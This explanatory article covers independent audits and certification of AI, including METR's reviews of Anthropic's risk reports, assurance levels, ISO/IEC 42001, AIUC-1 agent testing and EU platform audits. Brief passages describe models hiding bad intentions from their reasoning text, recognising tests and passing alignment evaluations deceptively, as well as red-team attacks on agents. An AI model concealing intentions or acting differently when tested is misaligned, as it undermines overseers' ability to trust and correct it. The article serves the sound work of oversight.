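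METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) took about ten weeks. METR read the full report, including the passages Anthropic planned to withhold from the public, and a draft review by an internal Anthropic team. It also saw samples from earlier behaviour tests and the evidence behind Anthropic's decision that Claude Opus 4 had not crossed one of the company's capability thresholds. Most of the evidence came from Anthropic, though METR also used its own earlier measurements of Claude models.

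METR therefore needed a way to decide how far to believe it. METR sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions to confirm, for example that nobody had trained the model in a way that would hide a dangerous ability. It asked Anthropic to let employees read the company's answers, so that anyone who gave a false answer would risk being contradicted by colleagues. It also asked to interview employees who hadn't seen the answers. Anthropic invited volunteers, but METR had interviewed only one person by the time it published, and noticed no substantial inconsistencies. If one in five employees had known of a problem, a single randomly chosen interviewee would have had a 20% chance of knowing about it, and a group of ten would have had an 89% chance of including someone who did.

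The most useful discovery came from a follow-up question about whether training had put pressure on the model's reasoning text. Such pressure matters because a model penalized for mentioning a bad intention may keep the intention but learn to stop mentioning it. Anthropic had at first indicated that the pressure was negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that this may not have been true, and revised parts of its report. A cooperative review can catch this kind of mistake but is much less likely to catch a lie, and METR acknowledged that its methods would not withstand a developer that tried to game them.

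### Where METR disagreed

METR agreed that the risk was low for Claude Opus 4 and Opus 4.1, but it raised three significant and nine minor issues with the final report. An earlier version of its review had listed six significant and seventeen minor ones.

Anthropic had argued that Opus 4 could not reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks. METR replied that a model might not need to write anything down if the reasoning was simple, such as "this is probably a test". Good results on behaviour tests would then be weaker evidence than Anthropic claimed. Anthropic also hadn't explained how it judged the difficulty of some kinds of sabotage, and that difficulty might depend heavily on Anthropic's precautions.

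None of this changed METR's conclusion, largely because Opus 4 had such limited abilities. That argument was sensible in 2025, but it gets weaker as models become more capable.

### Redactions, payment and the right to publish

Anthropic asked METR to comment publicly on its redactions. METR found the redactions small, clearly marked and justified, mostly because the missing details about training could have helped competitors. A few that mattered to METR's conclusions concerned how much more computing power had gone into Opus 4 than into an earlier model, and how Opus 4.1 differed from Opus 4. At METR's suggestion, Anthropic told readers what kind of information it had shared, but readers still had to trust METR's interpretation of it.

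Anthropic reviewed METR's text before publication under a confidentiality agreement, and the review led to no changes. METR had an informal understanding that the review was meant to prevent leaks and that Anthropic did not have to approve the conclusions. That understanding would have given METR little protection if Anthropic had disliked the result.

Payment was less of a concern. METR is funded mainly by donations, has not accepted funding from AI companies, and refuses donations from employees of frontier developers. However, it does use significant amounts of free access to these companies' models for research, engineering and evaluations. A developer unhappy with a review could make METR's work harder by withdrawing that access or declining the next review.

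### What the reviews of 2026 added

METR's 2026 reviews include more about what happened before the final version than its 2025 review did. METR (2026) reviewed two versions of Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, dated 11 February and 3 March, and published both reviews with an account of the differences. In the 2025 review, METR gave the number of issues it had dropped along the way but did not identify most of them. For the Opus 4.6 reviews, METR again saw the passages that Anthropic had withheld from the public, five in all, and Anthropic answered more than two dozen of its questions.

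In May, METR (2026) examined a different claim, that Opus 4.6 and less capable Anthropic models carried a very low risk of catastrophe from automating research and development. METR agreed with the claim but found the evidence in Anthropic's report inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of its own staff that had too few respondents and overly coarse questions, and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR said it would probably have rejected the conclusion from the report alone, but later evidence, including its own tests, persuaded it. METR still found the report's support for the claim inadequate after seeing Anthropic's planned revisions.

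If METR had said only that it agreed, readers would not have learned any of this. A company that reaches the right conclusion for bad reasons may well be wrong next time, so readers need the auditor's opinion of the evidence as well as of the claim.

METR also tried the approach on several companies at once. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed the risks from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The companies had no right of editorial approval, but each could drop out without METR announcing it. This probably made them easier to recruit. But a company expecting a bad result could also avoid one by dropping out, so readers can't assume that the companies in a report of this kind are typical.

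In October, Anthropic began to offer much deeper access. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had started to receive "employee-like access" and would publish its results. The company also named SecureBio and Accenture as evaluators. It wants evaluators to understand how tests of frontier models can go wrong and to hold no equity in the company they evaluate. METR has also worked inside OpenAI. According to METR's *Updates*, one METR employee and one from Redwood Research spent three weeks stress-testing the system that monitors OpenAI's internal AI agents.

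The new terms came too late to apply to *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which was based only on Anthropic's internal report of August 2026. Anthropic could have vetoed the entire review, but it made no redactions.

METR published the first results of the deeper access on 5 November. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models of mid-July were low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. This finding is more awkward for Anthropic than a dispute over the wording of a survey, because the company set the threshold to mark the point at which it should become concerned.

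However, readers can check less of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that it could help other developers speed up. METR was free to state its main conclusions and to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. In 2025 Anthropic had shown METR far less but hidden little of it from the public, so readers had to take a smaller share of METR's knowledge on trust.

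### Four levels of assurance

A reader who sees "independently reviewed by METR" on two reports can't quickly tell a ten-week review with an interview from a light one based on a single document. Brundage and colleagues designed their AI Assurance Levels to address this problem. They published the proposal in January 2026 through AVERI, an institute that former OpenAI employees founded to set standards for AI audits. According to *Toward Consistent Auditing of AI*, the proposal also had contributors from 27 other institutions.

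An audit's level of assurance depends on how much the auditor examines, how deeply and for how long, and on how much they must take on trust. The costs in the table are rough estimates by Brundage and colleagues.

| Level | Scope | Duration and cost | Access | What the auditor must trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | One system | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | API access to several versions, with reasoning text, plus a few internal documents | Most of what the company says |
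| AAL-2, moderate | One or more systems and wider company practices | Months at least; $1 million or more | Grey-box access, safety documents, decision records and interviews across departments | That the samples are typical and the company is not deceiving the auditor |
| AAL-3, high | All the company's activities | Several years; several million dollars a year | White-box access to every model and authority to examine anything | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent |
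| AAL-4, very high | The same, with physical checks on chips and buildings | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident records, hardware checks and surprise inspections as well | Very little, mainly that nobody has found an unknown way to cheat |

Audits at the two lower levels can catch mistakes and sloppiness but are unlikely to catch deliberate fraud. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI in general, which they define as systems no more than a year behind the best. They suggest AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies.

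Brundage and colleagues count METR's 2025 review among the first AAL-1 audits. Three of the paper's authors work at METR, so the rating isn't fully independent, but it seems about right. METR spent weeks on a narrow claim, saw some confidential material and relied heavily on Anthropic's statements. The review falls short of the AAL-1 description in one respect, because an AAL-1 auditor would normally run private tests on the model, and METR mostly assessed Anthropic's tests. Brundage and colleagues also concede that some other industries wouldn't call work at this level an audit. METR itself has said in the past that it did not claim to have audited anyone.

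Even AAL-1 was rare when they wrote, but they expected AAL-2 to become feasible by early to mid-2026 if companies and auditors first agreed on methods and on ways to protect trade secrets. Most outside evaluators had only black-box access at the time, though a few government institutes had seen reasoning text or internal documents. METR's autumn work at Anthropic had access similar to AAL-2, but an AAL-2 audit should take months, and METR published its findings only three weeks after Anthropic announced the arrangement.

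### Why the top two levels are not yet feasible

An AAL-3 auditor should be able to rule out any major training run that a company hasn't disclosed. Reading documents isn't enough, because a company that hides a model will also leave it out of the documents, so the auditor has to account for how the company used its computing power.

Suppose a developer owns 100,000 AI chips and its records account for 97% of their use over a year. The missing 3% may be idle time and bad bookkeeping, but it equals 11 days of computing on all 100,000 chips, which might be enough to train a model the developer wants to hide. The auditor would need much more complete records and some assurance that they were not fabricated.

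Brundage and colleagues want developers to keep records with cryptographic proof of which computation produced which model. The tools for this are immature, as are secure environments that let an auditor test a model without either side seeing the other's secrets. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried such an environment, but only on small systems that customers don't use. AAL-4 would also need ways to check that nobody had tampered with the chips. Brundage and colleagues borrow this standard from arms control because they think governments might one day need it to verify an agreement between the United States and China.

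An AAL-3 audit also faces organisational obstacles. It needs several accredited auditors who stay for years, funding from someone other than the auditee, and an oversight body that can inspect the audit. The oversight body and the accreditation programme were both still only proposals when the authors wrote. They thought AAL-3 might be ready by early 2027 and AAL-4 by late 2027 if significant investments began soon, but they labelled both dates uncertain.

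### One claim at four levels

Customers and governments have reason to care whether a developer's model weights are secure, because anyone who steals them can run the model without the developer's safeguards. But the claim "our model weights are secure" is too vague to audit until the developer says whom it wants to keep out, since a system that stops ordinary criminals may not stop a foreign intelligence service. For example, a developer might promise that only approved staff can copy the weights of its best model, and that nobody else has done so.

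At AAL-1, an auditor might read the security policy, interview the head of security and get a signed statement that no theft has occurred. These steps would reveal a missing policy or an obvious contradiction. Testing the chatbot would add almost nothing, because theft of the model doesn't change the chatbot's answers.

At AAL-2, the auditor would look for direct evidence. Engineers might admit that they share passwords when a deadline is close, and incident records might show an attempted theft that the policy never mentions. The auditor would also check a sample of access records. If managers approved 2,000 requests for access to the weights last year and 20 of them were improper, a random sample of 60 would miss all 20 about 54% of the time, while a sample of 300 would miss them all about 4% of the time. An auditor who found nothing in the smaller sample could honestly report a clean result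 even if a thief's request was among the 1,940 that weren't checked.

An AAL-3 auditor could continuously track every copy of the weights, including any in a customer's data centre, and could examine any system without negotiating access. This would uncover most attempts at concealment, but it would fail if someone had corrupted the monitoring software.

At AAL-4, the auditor would allow for the possibility that the company was lying. Several teams with no shared tools or suppliers would check the records, inspect buildings at short notice and test samples of the hardware. They still couldn't rule out a completely new method of theft. AAL-2 would probably be enough for most customers, but a government worried about a rival state stealing the weights would want more assurance than anyone can currently provide.

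### Why audit the whole company

The example also shows why Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine companies, not just models. A developer might protect its public product well but leave its research servers exposed, and an auditor who looked only at the product would give the developer a good report. They call it an abstraction error when an auditor assesses one part correctly but misjudges the company's overall risk.

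Developers also run many models at once. The public chatbot may be the best behaved of them, while employees use a more capable unreleased model with wider permissions and fewer filters. Parts that are safe separately may also be dangerous together. A model that refuses a harmful request in conversation might still carry it out as an agent if the task is split into harmless-looking steps.

They therefore want auditors to examine a company's models and software, its computing hardware, and its governance, meaning who makes safety decisions and under what pressure. The audits should address deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by AI systems, theft of models or data, and social harms such as emotional dependence on chatbots. If a company refuses access without a good reason, the auditor should draw an unfavourable conclusion, as financial auditors can.

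Wider access creates a security risk, because an auditor that knows several developers' secrets is an attractive target. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and in the other, attackers probed its public-facing systems. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive, but it now holds much more information that would interest attackers.

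Independence is also harder to arrange for a whole-company audit, which takes more staff and money. In other industries, a client that supplies 10% or 15% of an audit firm's fees can count as a threat to its independence. A firm that worked only for five frontier developers, and earned the same from each, would get 20% of its fees from each one. There may be too few frontier developers for a specialist firm to stay below the usual limits, which is one reason Brundage and colleagues want alternatives to payment by the company being audited. Many of the best-qualified people also own shares in these companies. Brundage and colleagues would bar them from leading an audit of a company whose shares they hold, but let them contribute if they disclose the holding.

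### When findings lapse

Under the proposal, auditors would state the conditions each finding depends on, such as the model version and its safety settings, and the finding would lapse automatically if any of them no longer held. Auditors would review things that change slowly, such as governance, once or twice a year, return after events such as a new release or a serious incident, and use software to watch for daily changes.

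Anthropic's 2025 report already had a simple version of this. It defined which future models its conclusion would cover, and METR agreed that Opus 4.1 was one of them. Anthropic wrote a separate report for Opus 4.6.

It is hard to decide which changes to a system should invalidate an audit. Developers adjust their systems constantly, so if every adjustment did, no finding would last long enough to be useful. If only a new model did, a company could loosen its filters right after the audit and keep advertising the result. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that there is no agreed threshold. Until there is one, the company has an interest in calling its changes minor, so the auditor should specify in advance which changes would invalidate the audit.

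### What the industry accepts

The Frontier Model Forum (2025), the frontier developers' industry body, proposes a more modest role for outsiders. It supports third-party assessments "where appropriate" and gives three uses for them: confirming a developer's safety claims, adding an independent method, and supplying expertise the developer lacks. It says that a developer's own staff normally assess a model's dangerous capabilities and then the safeguards against them, and that outsiders can support either stage.

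These are sensible uses, and METR's reviews are good examples of confirmation. But "where appropriate" leaves the choice to the developer, who may be least willing to commission an assessment when it is likely to go badly. A company with weak security could invite biologists to test whether its model helps people make weapons, publish their praise, and never let anyone examine its servers. Brundage and colleagues propose that every frontier developer undergo some auditing as standard practice, partly so that careful companies don't bear costs that careless ones avoid.

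Evaluators have started to set their own terms. Transluce's *AI Evaluator Forum* announced a network of independent evaluation organisations and a standard for their work. Brundage and colleagues call this standard, AEF-1, the first for frontier AI evaluation. They say it requires evaluators to disclose conflicts of interest, including financial dependence on the developer. They also cite it in support of two other rules, that payment must not depend on the result and that evaluators should choose their own methods. Governments are working on methods too. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026), whose members include the United States, Britain, Japan and the European Union, has written a best-practice document for third-party evaluators.

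AVERI's progress is easiest to judge against the targets in its paper. At least one company has provided the deeper access that AAL-2 requires, a few months later than the paper predicted. The paper also called for progress by the end of 2026 on ways to pay auditors that don't depend on the companies they audit. Donations, which fund METR, are one such way, and METR raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. It is less clear that donors would support a whole industry of auditors.

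### Whether auditors can keep up

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, doubts that the field is ready for words like "auditing" and "verifying". She works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity. Companies rarely make standardised claims that an outsider could cleanly confirm or refute, and nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a powerful model would try to escape human control. A model may do well on alignment tests because its training taught it to pass them. On this view, an auditor of such risks must rely on judgement because there is no equivalent of accounting rules.

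The pace of model releases makes this worse. METR's November review covered models from mid-July, and Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 in the same month as the review. An AAL-2 audit that took four months could easily be out of date by the time it was published.

Cotra is right about the hardest questions, but much of what METR caught didn't depend on answering them. Reviewers don't need a settled science of AI risk to notice that a missing survey answer isn't a "no", or to ask a company to check its statement about training. Auditors can also confirm that a test took place, that the company followed its own release rules, and that the model in use is the one that was tested. Much of this work could be automated to keep pace with new releases.

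For the harder questions, Cotra wants the evidence itself to be public, because other researchers can't develop standards from opaque judgements. Anthropic's November redactions make that harder. METR may well have judged the evidence correctly, but even METR and Anthropic researchers were unsure how to interpret much of it, and outside researchers who might have resolved that uncertainty can't see it.

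## Certificates for AI management and AI agents: ISO/IEC 42001 and AIUC-1

A bank buying a chatbot may ask the supplier for a certificate, because it won't get the access to the supplier's model that METR had at Anthropic. Suppliers can now get one under the international standard ISO/IEC 42001, which covers how a company manages AI, or under AIUC-1, a newer private standard that covers a particular AI agent. For an AIUC-1 certificate, the certifier attacks the agent with technical tests every quarter.

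### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers

ISO/IEC 42001, published in late 2023, sets requirements for an "AI management system", meaning the policies, responsibilities, procedures and reviews that a company uses to run its work with AI.

A certifying body, often a private firm, audits the management system in two stages. The auditors first review the system's documents and design, then check how well it operates, according to the Cloud Security Alliance's *What to Expect in the ISO 42001 Certification Process*. The certificate lasts three years, and the auditors return each year for a surveillance audit.

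LRQA's *ISO 42001 Client Information Note*, written by a certifier for its customers, describes what auditors check. In the first stage, they review documentation, including roles and responsibilities, plans for managing risks and for measurement, and records of internal audits and management reviews. In the second, they confirm that staff follow the policies, that the company has completed at least one internal audit and one management review, and that it has a systematic way of improving.

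At the hypothetical bank, the certifier's auditors would check the records of the fee test, as internal auditors do, and would not normally test the chatbot themselves. The standard also sets no limit on misleading answers. A bank that tolerates one in a thousand and a bank that tolerates fifty could both hold the certificate, as long as each ran its test and acted on the results.

The certificate is still useful, because a company that doesn't know which AI systems it uses can't test them. In a survey by BSI (2025), Britain's national standards body, only 22% of business leaders said their organisation had an established AI governance programme. BSI sells certification and so benefits from a low figure, but even if the true share were twice as high, a certified supplier would be ahead of most companies.

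Buyers should start with the certificate's scope statement, which identifies the part of the organisation and the activities that the auditors covered. A logo on the bank's website would not show this scope. If the bank's certificate read "management of AI systems used in retail customer service", it would cover the chatbot but not the model used to decide who gets a mortgage.

Separate accounting firms share the KPMG name, so a reader can easily mistake which one is certified. BSI had certified KPMG Australia by July 2025. KPMG LLP, the American firm, has its own, more recent certification, which it mentioned in an August 2026 announcement (KPMG (2026)). Between the two certifications, an American client who had heard that "KPMG is certified" would have been relying on an audit of a different firm.

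### Who checks the certifier

Trust in an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate depends on three kinds of organisation. ISO and IEC, two international standards bodies, publish the requirements. A certifier audits companies against them, and an accreditor checks that the certifier is competent and impartial. The certifier BSI, for example, is accredited for ISO/IEC 42001 by American, British and Dutch accreditors (ANAB, UKAS and RvA), according to its *AIUC Agentic AI Certification* page.

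Accreditors had no finished international standard for judging certifiers of AI management until ISO/IEC 42006 came out in July 2025. Sensiba, an American assurance firm, says that ANAB granted its first ISO/IEC 42001 accreditation in September 2024 and accredited Sensiba in May 2025, so some certifiers were working before the standard was finished. Anyone relying on an early certificate could reasonably ask whether the certifier has since shown that it meets ISO/IEC 42006.

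The new standard covers how a certifier manages its impartiality and conflicts of interest, how it is organised and financed, and what liability it carries, according to iTeh Standards' *ISO/IEC 42006:2025*. Its competence requirements for auditors and technical experts may be the hardest to meet. ICAEW's *New standard for firms certifying AI management systems* notes that the work takes technical, auditing, legal and ethical skills, as well as knowledge of the client's industry, and that one person rarely has them all. A certifier therefore needs a team, which costs more than sending one experienced auditor.

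ISO/IEC 42006 makes two certifiers more likely to reach the same verdict on the same company, but they would still be assessing the company rather than the model.

### British suppliers

When BSI published ISO/IEC 42006, it warned of a "wild west" of unchecked providers. It said that hundreds of firms in Britain offer AI assurance services. It also said, without giving a figure, that AI developers provide many of these services, which raises concerns about independence and rigour.

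An AI developer that also audits has conflicts of interest. If it sells customer-service models and assesses other companies' chatbots, it has a reason to be harsh on clients that use a rival's model, because they might switch to its own, and lenient on clients that already use its own. But developers know better than most people how models fail, so banning them from auditing would remove some of the best-qualified assessors from a market that already has too few.

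ISO/IEC 42006 deals with only part of this problem. It applies to bodies that certify AI management systems, so it does not cover a developer that sells a "fairness review" or a "safety assessment". City AM's *British body tames AI audit frontier with world’s first global standard* reported that most of the Big Four accounting firms were also developing AI assurance services in the hope of new revenue. These firms have long experience with independence rules, but they also have large consulting businesses, and many of the companies they might audit are already clients.

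There seems to be demand for outside validation. In BSI's survey, 63% of senior leaders said they would trust AI tools more if an outside organisation had validated them. The survey can't show whether they would distinguish between validation by an accredited certifier and validation by an unaccredited developer.

### How AIUC-1 tests an agent

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), an American start-up, launched AIUC-1 in 2025. *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* is the most useful independent account of the standard. Its author, Zeltser, is a cybersecurity executive who has written about earlier certifications. He counts more than 50 controls in six areas: safety, security, reliability, accountability, data and privacy, and society.

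AIUC-accredited auditors examine the company's controls. AIUC runs the technical tests, then reviews the material and issues the certificate. The compliance firm Schellman became the first accredited auditor in February 2026 (Schellman, 2026). BSI now also audits controls for AIUC-1, and Sensiba has provisional accreditation.

In July 2026, AIUC sent its *Response to Consultation* to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system. The response uses the risk of an agent making an unauthorized refund to show how controls and tests fit together. The auditor would look for settings that restrict which payment tools the agent can use, a limit on the number or size of transactions, and a log of every tool use. The company might also require a person to approve sensitive actions. A tester would then try to get the agent to break these restrictions.

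An ISO/IEC 42001 auditor might find a well-written refund policy and minutes showing that managers had discussed it, while an AIUC-1 tester could find that the same company's AI agent pays anyone who claims to be a supervisor.

Repeating the tests every quarter is an advantage because companies change their agents often. If a supplier swaps the underlying model the day after a test, up to three months could pass before AIUC tests the new one, compared with up to a year under a yearly audit. AIUC told the Board that a bank should reassess an agent after any material change, including a new model version, new instructions, new tools or wider permissions. This would be stricter than quarterly testing, and is much the same as the remedy Brundage and colleagues proposed for audits of frontier developers.

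AIUC also advised against treating a model's written reasoning as an authoritative account of what it did. It prefers records of actions, such as which tools an agent used, with what permissions and what result. This is clearly right for refunds, because a record can show whether the money was paid. But reasoning text helped OpenAI see whether a model was planning to lie, and a payment log would be a poor substitute for that.

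The tests don't cover everything in the standard. Zeltser notes that some of the controls on safety and society require judgement, and that a company can satisfy them with documents alone. He also says AIUC-1 doesn't define "AI agent", so the supplier decides what counts as one and which one to certify. AIUC offered the Financial Stability Board a definition in July, so it could presumably add one to its own standard.

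KPMG LLP holds both certificates. Its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate concerns the firm's management of AI, while its AIUC-1 certificate covers one agent, aIQ Capture, which went through more than 900 technical tests. CFO Dive describes aIQ Capture as a tool that interviews KPMG's own staff by voice to collect their expertise. The tests give no information about other AI tools, including any that KPMG uses to check clients' accounts.

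The 900 tests are also weaker evidence than their number suggests, because they covered several kinds of failure, including false statements, harmful content and obedience to malicious instructions hidden in text. If KPMG's agent had passed 100 tests for each of nine kinds, its true failure rate for any one kind could still be as high as about 3%. To KPMG's credit, one of its executives told CFO Dive that certification "doesn't actually eliminate or provide immunity from risks".

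### The pairing with SOC 2

American companies that store or process data for others often give customers a SOC 2 report, with an independent accountant's opinion on the company's controls for areas such as security and privacy. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) sets the criteria. In a comment published by the CPPA, California's privacy regulator, the AICPA said that accountants doing such work must be independent "in both fact and appearance".

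SOC 2 reports come in two types. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on a particular day, and a Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period of months. METR, which reviewed Anthropic's risk reports, has published a *2025 SOC 2 Type 1 Report* about itself. The auditor examined METR's description of one software platform as of 1 August 2025 and whether its controls were suitably designed. The report is useful to a developer deciding whether to trust METR with secrets, but it doesn't cover how well METR judges AI risk.

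In October 2026 the AICPA and AIUC announced a certification that combines SOC 2 with AIUC-1. They claim it is the first comprehensive, independent review of the business risk from AI systems and agents (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*). Targeted News Service reports that partners at the accounting firm EisnerAmper helped develop it.

If the two halves divide the work as they do now, an accountant would examine the supplier's general controls, an AIUC-1 auditor would examine the controls on the agent, and AIUC would run the tests. For a chatbot supplier, the accountant might check that the supplier cancels the passwords of employees who leave. AIUC might pose as a customer and try to talk the chatbot into revealing somebody else's balance. The combination makes sense because a supplier could easily pass one of these checks and fail the other.

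| | ISO/IEC 42001 | SOC 2 | AIUC-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | How a company manages AI | A service company's controls over data and systems | One AI agent and the controls on it |
| Who sets the criteria | ISO and IEC | The AICPA | AIUC |
| Who does the work | A certifying body | An independent accounting firm | An auditor examines controls and AIUC runs tests |
| Who checks the auditor | A national accreditor | Other accountants, through peer review | AIUC |
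| Direct tests of the AI | Not normally | Not normally | Before certification and every quarter |
| What the buyer can ask for | The certificate and its scope | The report, with the accountant's opinion | The certificate, the audit report and the latest quarterly results |

Zeltser recommends asking for the quarterly results because the certificate reflects only the annual audit. Zeno.FM's *AIUC-1*, an interview with Schellman and an AIUC co-founder, mentions an audit report of about 100 pages. A large bank may have staff to read it, but a shop that wants a chatbot for its website probably doesn't and will see only that the supplier is certified.

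"Comprehensive" is also a stronger claim than AIUC itself made in July, when it told the Financial Stability Board that a provider's certificates do not on their own show that a bank has set up the product safely. A certified chatbot's configuration could start to drift from the certified version as soon as the bank connected it to its own payment system.

The SOC 2 half of the combined certificate may change soon. O'Bannon (2026) reports in *AICPA Proposes Update of SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria* that the AICPA is consulting on new criteria until 15 January 2027. If the criteria change, two suppliers with the same combined certificate might have met different requirements.

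### The Delve allegations

The new certification benefits from SOC 2's familiar name, but SOC 2's reputation suffered in 2026. In March, the anonymous group DeepDelver alleged in *Delve* (2026) that Delve, an American start-up that sells software for passing compliance audits, produced fake evidence, wrote auditors' conclusions for them, and used firms that approved reports without proper checks. IANS Research's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) noted that, if the allegations are accurate, hundreds of companies may be relying on SOC 2 reports and ISO 27001 information security certificates that don't reflect any real testing.

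Delve denied the claims. It said that it doesn't issue reports, that independent auditors are responsible for the final opinions, and that the supposedly pre-filled evidence consisted of standard templates.

According to WeMoral's *Delve sold fake compliance then called the whistleblower a hacker*, 493 of 494 leaked reports were nearly identical, down to the same typing error. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because auditors use a lot of standard wording and a mistake in a shared template would appear in every report. Identical test results for companies with different systems would be much harder to explain. WeMoral also reports that Y Combinator, which had invested in Delve, cut ties with it and that customers brought a class action, but neither event proves the allegations.

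Even so, the arrangement that Delve described in its defence is worrying. Its software prepared the evidence, an outside firm signed the opinion, and each could blame the other if something went wrong. Delve promised to do in days what normally takes months, and it had raised $32 million at a $300 million valuation, according to Captain Compliance's *The Delve Scandal*. Customers were evidently willing to pay for speed. Many needed a report to close a sale and had little reason to want a thorough one.

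Chio (2026) argues in *SOC 2 Is Broken. The Delve Scandal Is Showing Us How* that the case exposes a gap between how a document describes a supplier and what happens inside it. The AICPA can narrow this gap through peer review, in which accounting firms review each other's work. Its Peer Review Board has given reviewers guidance on the risks in SOC 2 engagements, according to the Journal of Accountancy. But peer review takes place after customers have already relied on the reports.

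AIUC's tests should be harder to fake. According to Zeno.FM, AIUC and Schellman argue that an agent either passes thousands of simulated attacks or it doesn't, so nobody can compete by offering an easier audit. This argument is persuasive for the tests, as long as the tester is strict. It applies less well to controls that a supplier can meet with documents, where the supplier still chooses and pays the auditor.

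### AIUC's many roles

AIUC determines how strict the testing is, and it has an unusual number of roles. It writes the standard, accredits the auditors, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells insurance for AI agents. It also helps suppliers prepare for the tests. The Cloud Security Alliance describes AIUC's team working with a company to fix gaps in its policies, practices and technology before AIUC tests the result.

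That last role is the most troubling. If AIUC helped a supplier design its refund limit, a failed test would reflect badly on AIUC's own advice. Arthur Andersen had the same problem at Enron. The outside auditor provides some protection, but it needs AIUC's accreditation to stay in the business, so it may hesitate to say that AIUC's tests were too easy.

Zeltser compares the arrangement to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when companies paid the agencies that rated them and ratings were too generous. The comparison is only partly fair, because rating agencies lost some reputation when a highly rated bond failed but didn't have to repay investors. AIUC's founders say that losses on certified agents would directly cost AIUC money, which would give it a financial incentive for caution that the rating agencies lacked.

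BSI also has overlapping roles. It publishes standards, gathered the British experts who contributed to ISO/IEC 42006, and sells certification under ISO/IEC 42001. But three accreditors can inspect BSI's certification work and withdraw their approval. AIUC has no equivalent oversight for AIUC-1. It could get this fairly cheaply by having an outside body accredit auditors and letting other firms prepare clients.

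AIUC acknowledges some of this. It told the Financial Stability Board that it has a commercial interest in outside assurance, and it warned that reliance on a few providers or methods could produce "correlated false confidence". If every bank bought agents that had passed the same tests, a weakness those tests missed could appear at all the banks at once. An insurer would also face the resulting claims together.

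### Whether insurance keeps the tests honest

Ordinary business insurance policies often neither explicitly include nor exclude losses caused by AI, which insurers call silent cover. If insurers start to exclude such losses, companies will need separate policies, and an insurer that offers these only for certified agents can make certification nearly compulsory. Neely (2026) goes further in *AIUC $40m*, writing that the premium becomes the audit and that nobody will be able to deploy an agent that nobody will insure.

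The market for dedicated AI insurance is not yet well established. *Does AI need its own insurance market?* (Snape, 2026) reports that dedicated AI policies are gaining ground, but that much of the risk still cuts across existing cover for cyberattacks, professional mistakes, directors' liability and accidents. Other insurers are adding AI to policies they already sell. In September, the insurer CFC added explicit AI cover to its intellectual property policy (Recamara, 2026, *CFC adds affirmative AI cover to its IP policy*). A company that can get cover this way has less need for an AIUC certificate.

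The incentive also depends on who pays the claims. Suppose a weak agent has a 3% chance each year of causing a $2 million claim, which averages $60,000 a year, and AIUC would earn $50,000 a year by certifying and insuring it. If AIUC paid every claim itself, it would lose $10,000 a year on average and should refuse. If other insurers paid 90% of each claim, AIUC's average cost would fall to $6,000, and it would gain $44,000 a year by accepting. These figures are invented, but the question of who pays does apply to AIUC, because its insurance runs through Lloyd's of London, a marketplace where many insurers share risks. Those insurers would want strict tests, but they don't run them.

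Insurance also does little about harm that never becomes a claim. If the bank's chatbot told 10,000 customers that a transfer was free and each was charged $5, they would lose a total of $50,000, but hardly any would sue over $5, so the insurer might pay nothing. The insurer would be far more concerned about an agent that made a single wrong payment of $50,000. A premium is therefore a better guide to the risk of large, visible losses than to whether a company follows an ethics clause about honesty or fairness.

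Claims data could eventually show how much the certificate is worth, but not soon. Suppose certification halves the yearly chance of a serious claim, from 2% to 1%. An insurer would need about 2,300 certified agents and 2,300 similar uncertified ones to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference within a year. It would also have to allow for the possibility that careful companies are more likely to seek certification. Neely writes that the price of trusting an agent now "has a number on it", but he doesn't give a premium or compare premiums for certified and uncertified agents. AIUC could offer some evidence sooner by publishing how many agents fail its tests the first time and what their suppliers had to change before they passed.

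## The European Union's mandatory audits of large online platforms

Unlike AIUC-1 certification, which is voluntary, audits of the largest online platforms in the European Union are compulsory. Article 37 of the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms, requires an independent audit every year. These are the largest working example of compulsory audits that cover algorithms. They cover algorithms because the platforms' duties include explaining how their software ranks posts and videos and assessing what harm it might do.

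### Who is audited, and under what rules

The audits apply to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. The European Commission, the EU's executive, decides which services qualify and enforces the rules against them. Peers (2026) reports in *Digital Services Act* that the Commission added ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox in August 2026, classing ChatGPT as a search engine. X's duties began four months after its designation. On the same timetable, ChatGPT's would begin around December 2026, so its first audit is still to come.

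Article 37, reprinted in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, requires platforms to undergo the audits "at their own expense". They choose the auditor, within three limits. The firm must not have sold the platform other services related to the audited matters in the 12 months before the audit, and must promise not to do so in the 12 months after it. It can't audit the same platform under Article 37 for more than ten consecutive years, and its fee can't depend on the result.

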